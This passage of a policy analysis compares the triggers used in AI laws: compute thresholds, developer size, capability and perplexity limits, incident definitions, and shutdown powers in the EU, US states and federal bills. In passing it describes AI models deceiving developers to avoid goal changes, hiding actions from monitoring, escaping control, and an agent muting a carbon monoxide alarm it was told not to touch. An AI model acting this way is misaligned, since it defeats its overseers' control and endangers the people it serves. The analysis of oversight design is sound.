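Companies often build on each other's models, so the Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. Under the guidelines, which are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act, the company becomes responsible if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

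The one-third threshold is high. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate took 10 to 20 percent of total compute in 2025. A company could therefore repeat all of that refinement on another developer's model, perhaps changing its behaviour a great deal, without taking on the duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

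### SB 1047: two gates and a duty of care

California's Senate Bill 1047 applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, at a cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost threshold because critics had pointed out that cheaper computing would eventually bring many ordinary models over a fixed compute threshold.

The cost test solves that problem but makes coverage depend on the price of computing time. Suppose an hour on one chip costs $2, and the chips run as efficiently as Meta's did. Training with 10^26 FLOP then costs about $140 million, so the bill covers the model. If the hourly price halves, the same training run costs $70 million and the bill no longer covers the model, although it is just as capable.

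Developers of covered models would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer's carelessness led to such a harm, the attorney general could seek damages. The threshold thus determined which developers had these duties, but their liability for damages depended on carelessness and harm. Illinois's SB 3444 later combined similar elements to protect developers from liability instead.

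This design limits the consequences of a badly placed compute threshold. If a harmless model fell above the threshold, its developer would have had to write a plan and run tests, but would never have paid damages. The design doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers would have faced only ordinary liability law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, who called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to allow for changing the metric as well as the number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold.

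### Capable models below the lines

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which illustrated Newsom's point. The small model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train it to work through a problem before replying. The research group Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

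Models like these do better when they use more computing power to answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 89 percent, with no change in training compute. According to *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. None of the government thresholds the paper reviews counts this run-time compute.

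Reinforcement learning counts as training, but it can greatly improve a model while adding little to its total training compute. When legislators first considered compute thresholds, developers were thought to spend about 99 percent of their compute on pre-training, so one number captured nearly everything that mattered. That is less true when reinforcement learning uses a fifth of the compute but provides much of the model's skill.

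Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between compute and ability. The small model can acquire some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute, and the EU guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model. New York's RAISE Act does cover some distilled models.

Better algorithms reduce the compute that every developer needs to train a model of a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that they contribute as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on that threshold, would take only about 10^24 by mid-2026.

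DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how much a more efficient design can reduce training compute. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the 37 billion parameters in use, a third of the EU's threshold, and 6 × 10^25 if it counts all of them, six times the threshold. The lower figure is right, because unused parameters add no computation, but an official who applied the formula mechanically could easily get the higher one. DeepSeek built R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1, on this model.

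### The growing number above them

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Only two of its numerical estimates were above 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The number of models above the EU's compute threshold has kept growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

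Many of these models will be far behind the frontier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that released a similar model in the EU today would have to notify the Commission, although much better models have been available for years. The company would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, because the Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time.

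But officials have to assess every rebuttal, and the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 165 forecast models reached the EU market, there would be between four and five models for each member of staff.

The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for this to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded the model. In a study for the Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose reviewing the threshold regularly. The Commission put a review on its priority list for 2026 but had not committed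 to a change by April.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded most of the models on Epoch AI's list in 2025, but it would only halve the number covered in the 2028 forecast. Frontier models are using more training compute, while the compute needed for a given capability is falling. A higher threshold would therefore cover fewer models unnecessarily, but it would miss even more of the efficient models that can do the same things with less compute.

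### What counts as training

A rule with a compute threshold must also define training. The EU generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission has made several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Counts towards the EU line? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
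| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI system has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. This is sensible, but it requires developers to keep records of the compute used for samples they discarded.

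Training runs often fail partway through, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. The EU's general rule suggests that the lost work doesn't count, since it contributed nothing to the finished model, but the guidelines don't give this case as an example.

Continual learning would make a compute trigger even harder to apply. If a model keeps updating its parameters while people use it, its total training compute keeps rising. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life, so a model could cross the threshold long after release. But a popular model can use far more compute answering questions than it used in training, and if regulators counted all of that, they would mostly be measuring how many people used it. They would have to separate the compute that changes the model from the compute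 that only produces answers, which may be hard in a system that learns from every conversation.

Compute thresholds are also hard to apply when AI systems do the research. The Commission lets developers exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used in an experiment that leads researchers to a more efficient training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. The exception doesn't clearly apply, because a model made the discovery, so it is unclear how much of the first model's compute, if any, should count towards the successor's total.

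Governments could answer these questions differently, so two US states could both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and still disagree about whether a particular model had crossed it.

### Who checks the number

Authorities mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify those reports.

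The Commission accepts compute estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent, so a company can in good faith report a figure on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. For example, a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, may have used 1.2 × 10^25, which is just above it.

Estimates made by outsiders are much rougher. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores. In trials on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one trial, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator using that method would have wrongly concluded that the model was above the EU's threshold.

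Billing records from cloud companies would help, and Ansari rates them as usable now. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no cloud bill. Chips could instead keep a tamper-resistant count of their operations. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

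Weak checks make evasion easier. A developer near the compute threshold can train a little less, favour methods that don't count towards it, or choose the most convenient estimate. If the developer uses less compute, the rule may have worked as intended, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that stopping training early may lead to the release of a model that makes more mistakes. The temptation is greatest for companies close to the threshold, since those far above it have little to gain. Audits could catch some evasion, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to cost a great deal without improving safety much.

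The EU's duties apply to models that companies place on the market. A model used internally counts as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research could probably stay outside the rules, however much compute was used to train it.

### Compute as a first filter

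Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, see a FLOP count as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and accept that it can't show that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, going back decades, and by mid-2025 fewer than 1 percent of them were known to exceed the EU's threshold. A regulator with a small staff can start with those few, which come from most of the leading developers, and leave nearly everyone else alone.

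The European think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a compute threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that the law should not favour one technical method over another, and that it may soon be a poor guide to risk. But Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are thorough critics of the approach, concede that nobody has yet found a model property that works better as a trigger.

The defence is strongest when crossing the threshold has only mild consequences. It suits Biden's order, which mainly required developers to report information. It suits the EU's AI Act less well, because the full duties apply before anyone has examined the model and continue while a company contests them. A careful developer would do much of the required testing anyway, but a company with an outdated model may spend money on compliance for little benefit.

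A filter also needs a backup method for finding the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models. Yet according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down its list.

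## Capability and developer size as triggers

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so legislators could use the ability itself as the trigger. A capability trigger applies when a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a nerve agent, or reaches a set score on a test. A developer trigger depends on the company, usually how much it spends or earns. American laws on frontier models combine a developer trigger with a compute threshold and leave most questions about capability to the companies.

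### The template that the states share

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law that became the model for these triggers. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

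A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
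- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer can break SB 53 without harming anyone, for instance by ignoring its own framework. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but this penalty does not seem to apply to them.

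New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that applied to developers spending more than $100 million a year on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban, cut the penalties and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

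Illinois then added an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates when the law's duties begin.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would block certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the draft would most affect laws like these three, because it targets rules on how companies develop models.

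| | Company size, in addition to 10^26 operations | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $500 million in revenue for the full duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025, since amended |
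| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $50 million in revenue for any duties | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |

All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

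Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold but measures size by both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

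### Capability thresholds that developers write

The state laws use capability triggers, but the developers write them. A large developer's framework must define the thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe the precautions that follow. Because the developer has to obey its own framework, a legal duty can arise when a model crosses one of these thresholds.

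A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by wording its promises vaguely. Suppose one company promises extra security if its model helps biology graduates complete three of five listed steps towards making a pathogen. Another promises "appropriate measures" if its model gives experts "meaningful" help. If both broke their promises, an official could prove it against the first company but would struggle to prove it against the second, so the more careful company faces the greater legal risk.

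The Illinois audit only partly solves this problem. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law and on its internal controls, but does not have to assess whether the developer set its capability thresholds low enough.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Licensed auditors would also judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This would make vague promises less useful, but weighing benefits against risk would be much harder for auditors than checking whether a company had followed its own rules.

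### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. Their argument against using capability as the main trigger has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities and tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.
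2. If the law applies only after a developer finds something dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look.
3. The leading companies and their spending change more slowly than their models do.

They conclude that the law should first identify large developers and then make them investigate.

The premise that capability is hard to measure is strongest for duties that apply during training. An unfinished model's capabilities may be indeterminate, and researchers disagree about which results should worry them. For example, experiments have suggested that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear how well this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. The premise is weaker for duties that apply at release, when evaluators can test the finished model. Even then, measurements of capability are less reliable if the model recognises that it is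 being tested.

Capability triggers can give developers an incentive not to test their models, the same incentive that Ramakrishnan found in tort law. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a capability that would trigger $40 million in legal duties. Running the test has an expected cost of $13 million, and skipping it costs nothing. Developers have other reasons to test, especially for skills they want to sell. A company that advertises its model's coding ability will probably learn something about its hacking ability too. The incentive is most worrying for traits that no customer wants, such as a tendency to deceive supervisors.

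If the law required every large developer to run the test, a capability trigger could add duties for the models that need them. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for something like this in a footnote, saying it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. They urge caution because experts don't yet agree on what those capabilities are or what would prove that a model has them.

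Spending does seem to change slowly, but a threshold based on it can still need frequent adjustment. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests come to about $330 million a year for a large developer and $3.3 billion for a very large one. The illustrative $1 billion falls between them, so even people who agree on the type of trigger may choose very different numbers. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheap to build, the department could not extend the rules to smaller companies without a new law.

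A better argument for a developer trigger is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent that knows little about biology and a weak model trained on dangerous biological data. Each could look fairly safe when tested separately, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

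Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their products, so requiring a report after every change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest reports at regular intervals, with extra ones for major decisions. SB 53 instead requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model and asks large developers to explain how they decide what is substantial.

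Their sample trigger depends on the aim of the research as well as the developer's size. It counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". An official would therefore have to examine a project's purpose and likely capabilities before adding up what the company spent on it.

### Four developers and three size tests

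The table applies three rules to four fictional developers whose finances have been stable for several years.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader with $20 billion in annual revenue, $15 billion in AI spending and a model above 10^26 | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Research lab with no revenue, $2 billion in annual AI spending and a model above 10^26 | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
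| Small firm with $30 million in annual revenue and a dangerous biology model trained with 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $100 billion in annual revenue, $3 billion spent each year on product recommendations and no model above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if officials agree that the work isn't general-purpose AI |

The research lab shows the weakness of a revenue test. It spends $6 billion over three years and may have one of the world's most capable models, yet it avoids the FRONTIER Act's fullest duties because it sells nothing. The bill requires both high revenue and high spending. If either were enough, it would classify the lab as large. New York's original test would also have covered the lab if more than $100 million of its annual spending went on compute.

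Small firms are the hardest case for anyone who favours developer triggers. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that further legislation may be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think a separate set of rules might work if only a few smaller companies had such models. If many people had them, strict controls on possession would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into making critical infrastructure resilient.

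They also reply that the largest developers would still create special risks and need special rules. That is a good reason to keep a developer trigger, but it would still miss the small firm's biology model. A capability trigger could cover that model however little the firm earned or spent. But officials would first have to find the model, and a firm with few staff may never have run the relevant tests.

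Splitting up a company is easier to deal with. A developer that spends $1.5 billion might divide the work between two subsidiaries so that each spends $750 million. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including common control tests in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

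The drafting still matters. SB 53 combines the revenues of companies under direct or indirect common control, but doesn't clearly combine their training compute. The Illinois text defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which makes it harder for partners to divide a training run between them. The FRONTIER Act defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so it could be read literally to exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Congress could easily correct this.

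The retailer shows that wealth alone does not bring a company under these laws. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to write product descriptions, however, SB 53 would count all its revenue, including grocery sales, and immediately classify it as a large developer. Writing a framework for such a harmless use would be wasteful, but even if it cost $5 million, that would be less than 0.2 percent of the retailer's AI spending. The demand on officials' time would matter more if many companies were in this position.

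### A ban based on traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses capability as a trigger much more directly. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause advanced AI development.

*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. Lists of traits are prone to this problem because a trait that sounds futuristic when a statute is written can soon describe an ordinary product. For example, a ban on any system that can "write and run software without human help" would cover not only a research system that redesigns itself, but also a coding assistant that fixes a shop's website.

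Supporters could answer that an existing system may already be too dangerous, so covering it isn't necessarily a mistake. That is reasonable, but the trait then has to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A legislator could add a minimum level of skill or autonomy, but would then need a test to measure it. As with a compute threshold, overbreadth matters more when the rule's consequences are severe, such as a ban that could remove a useful product.

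Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a ban concerns what developers do with AI as well as what it can do, so their internal records might provide evidence. But developers already want to automate much of their research, and a model can contribute by suggesting an experiment, writing the code or running the whole project. A workable ban would have to specify how much of the work humans must do.

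### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a numerical alternative. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits that change over time. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

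Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, the formula is:

*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)*

Suppose a model predicts four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. The perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 1.8. Because lower perplexity is better, a model would cross a capability threshold by falling below it.

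This measure has two advantages over a FLOP count. A more efficient training method can lower perplexity without using more compute, so the measure would capture progress that a compute threshold misses. Developers can also calculate it repeatedly during training, which partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about measuring capability early. But everyone would have to use the same text and account for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Inspectors would also need to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would do unusually well.

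On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but made three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). The first is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because a model may become much better at planning or using software without becoming better at predicting ordinary text.

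Kaplan also argues that perplexity is easy to manipulate. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the next most likely token 0.2. A developer could flatten these to 0.6 and 0.4. The model's first choice would stay the same, but its perplexity on that token would rise from 1.25 to 1.67, so it would look less capable. An inspector with full access might notice this trick, but probably not every variation on it.

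The last objection is that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's skills without improving its text prediction to match. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that future risks may depend more on particular training techniques, including some forms of reinforcement learning, than on training compute. If they are right, the limit could increase risk by leading developers to choose a more dangerous method.

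Perplexity therefore seems useful mainly as a first filter, like a FLOP count. Regulators could combine it with tests of specific skills, although each additional test would give developers another result to dispute.

### What counts as an incident

Other rules apply only after a model does something. The table shows whether four events would count as incidents under the three state laws and two federal bills, assuming each law or bill covers the developer. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a separate U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran.

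| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but nobody has yet suffered harm | No | Yes | No |
| A model in ordinary use hides its actions from the developer's monitoring | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |
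| An agent escapes control for a day, without deceiving its developer or doing any damage | No | Yes | Yes, if it pursued a goal nobody intended |
| An agent's unintended conduct kills 12 hospital patients | Only if it had escaped control | Only if it had escaped control | Yes |

The states' treatment of stolen weights is hard to defend because a developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, when it is too late for officials to prepare. The Great American AI Act draft removed the requirement of actual harm but left out deception, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act restored deception and kept the broader rules on stolen weights and loss of control.

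The deadlines also start at different points. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that an incident occurred, but confirms it only on 10 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March. California requires one within 15 days of discovery, and the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 10 March and has until 25 March to report it. A deadline that runs from reasonable belief gives developers less room to delay an investigation.

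There are no official figures yet for judging how well the reports work. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by the same date, considering how early and simply developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this.

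### Two ways to order a shutdown

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the federal government restrict a model in an emergency. Compute or company size would determine which developers could receive orders, but issuing an order would depend on danger or on what a model had done.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) notes that a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

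| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an order | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Developers covered | Those that trained a model above 10^26 | Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue from models that cost over $100 million in compute |
| Training | Can stop it | No express power to stop it |
| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, renewable | No fixed limit |
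| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because it allows a shutdown only after an incident has happened. If a developer's tests showed that an unreleased model could design a deadly pathogen, the Homeland Security Secretary could not act on that result alone. The Commerce Secretary might be able to act under the FRONTIER Act, but would have to show that the danger was impending.

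In another way, the text is much broader than the press release suggests, because it covers many incidents that involve no harm. These include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The case of the heating agent that muted a carbon monoxide alarm would probably qualify even if the tenant had been unhurt, because Hobday had told the model not to touch safety equipment.

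A popular AI system could produce many incidents even if it rarely failed. If a model performs 500 million tasks a day and pursues an unintended goal in one of every 10 million, its developer must report 50 incidents a day. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so most of these would not justify a shutdown. Officials would still have to find the serious cases among them, and developers that monitored their models more closely would have more to report. The reports would be more useful if incidents that caused no harm had to be reported only above a minimum level of severity.

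The FRONTIER Act's trigger for emergency orders, by contrast, could exclude serious dangers. It relies on a definition of catastrophic risk taken mostly from SB 53, where the definition mainly determines what developers must assess and disclose. If a model were about to cause 40 deaths, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order unless more injuries or enough property damage were also likely. The bill does go beyond SB 53 by including help with cyberweapons.

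The bills also treat mistakes by officials differently. A FRONTIER Act order must include the conditions for ending it and expires unless the Secretary renews it, but courts cannot block a provisional order while it is in force. A company can challenge a Kill Switch Act order before a federal appeals court within 60 days. It can also ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the order stays in force in the meantime. A combined law could use the FRONTIER Act's time limits and the Kill Switch Act's requirement that developers build and maintain the means to shut a system down. Officials could not use either bill to recall a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers.
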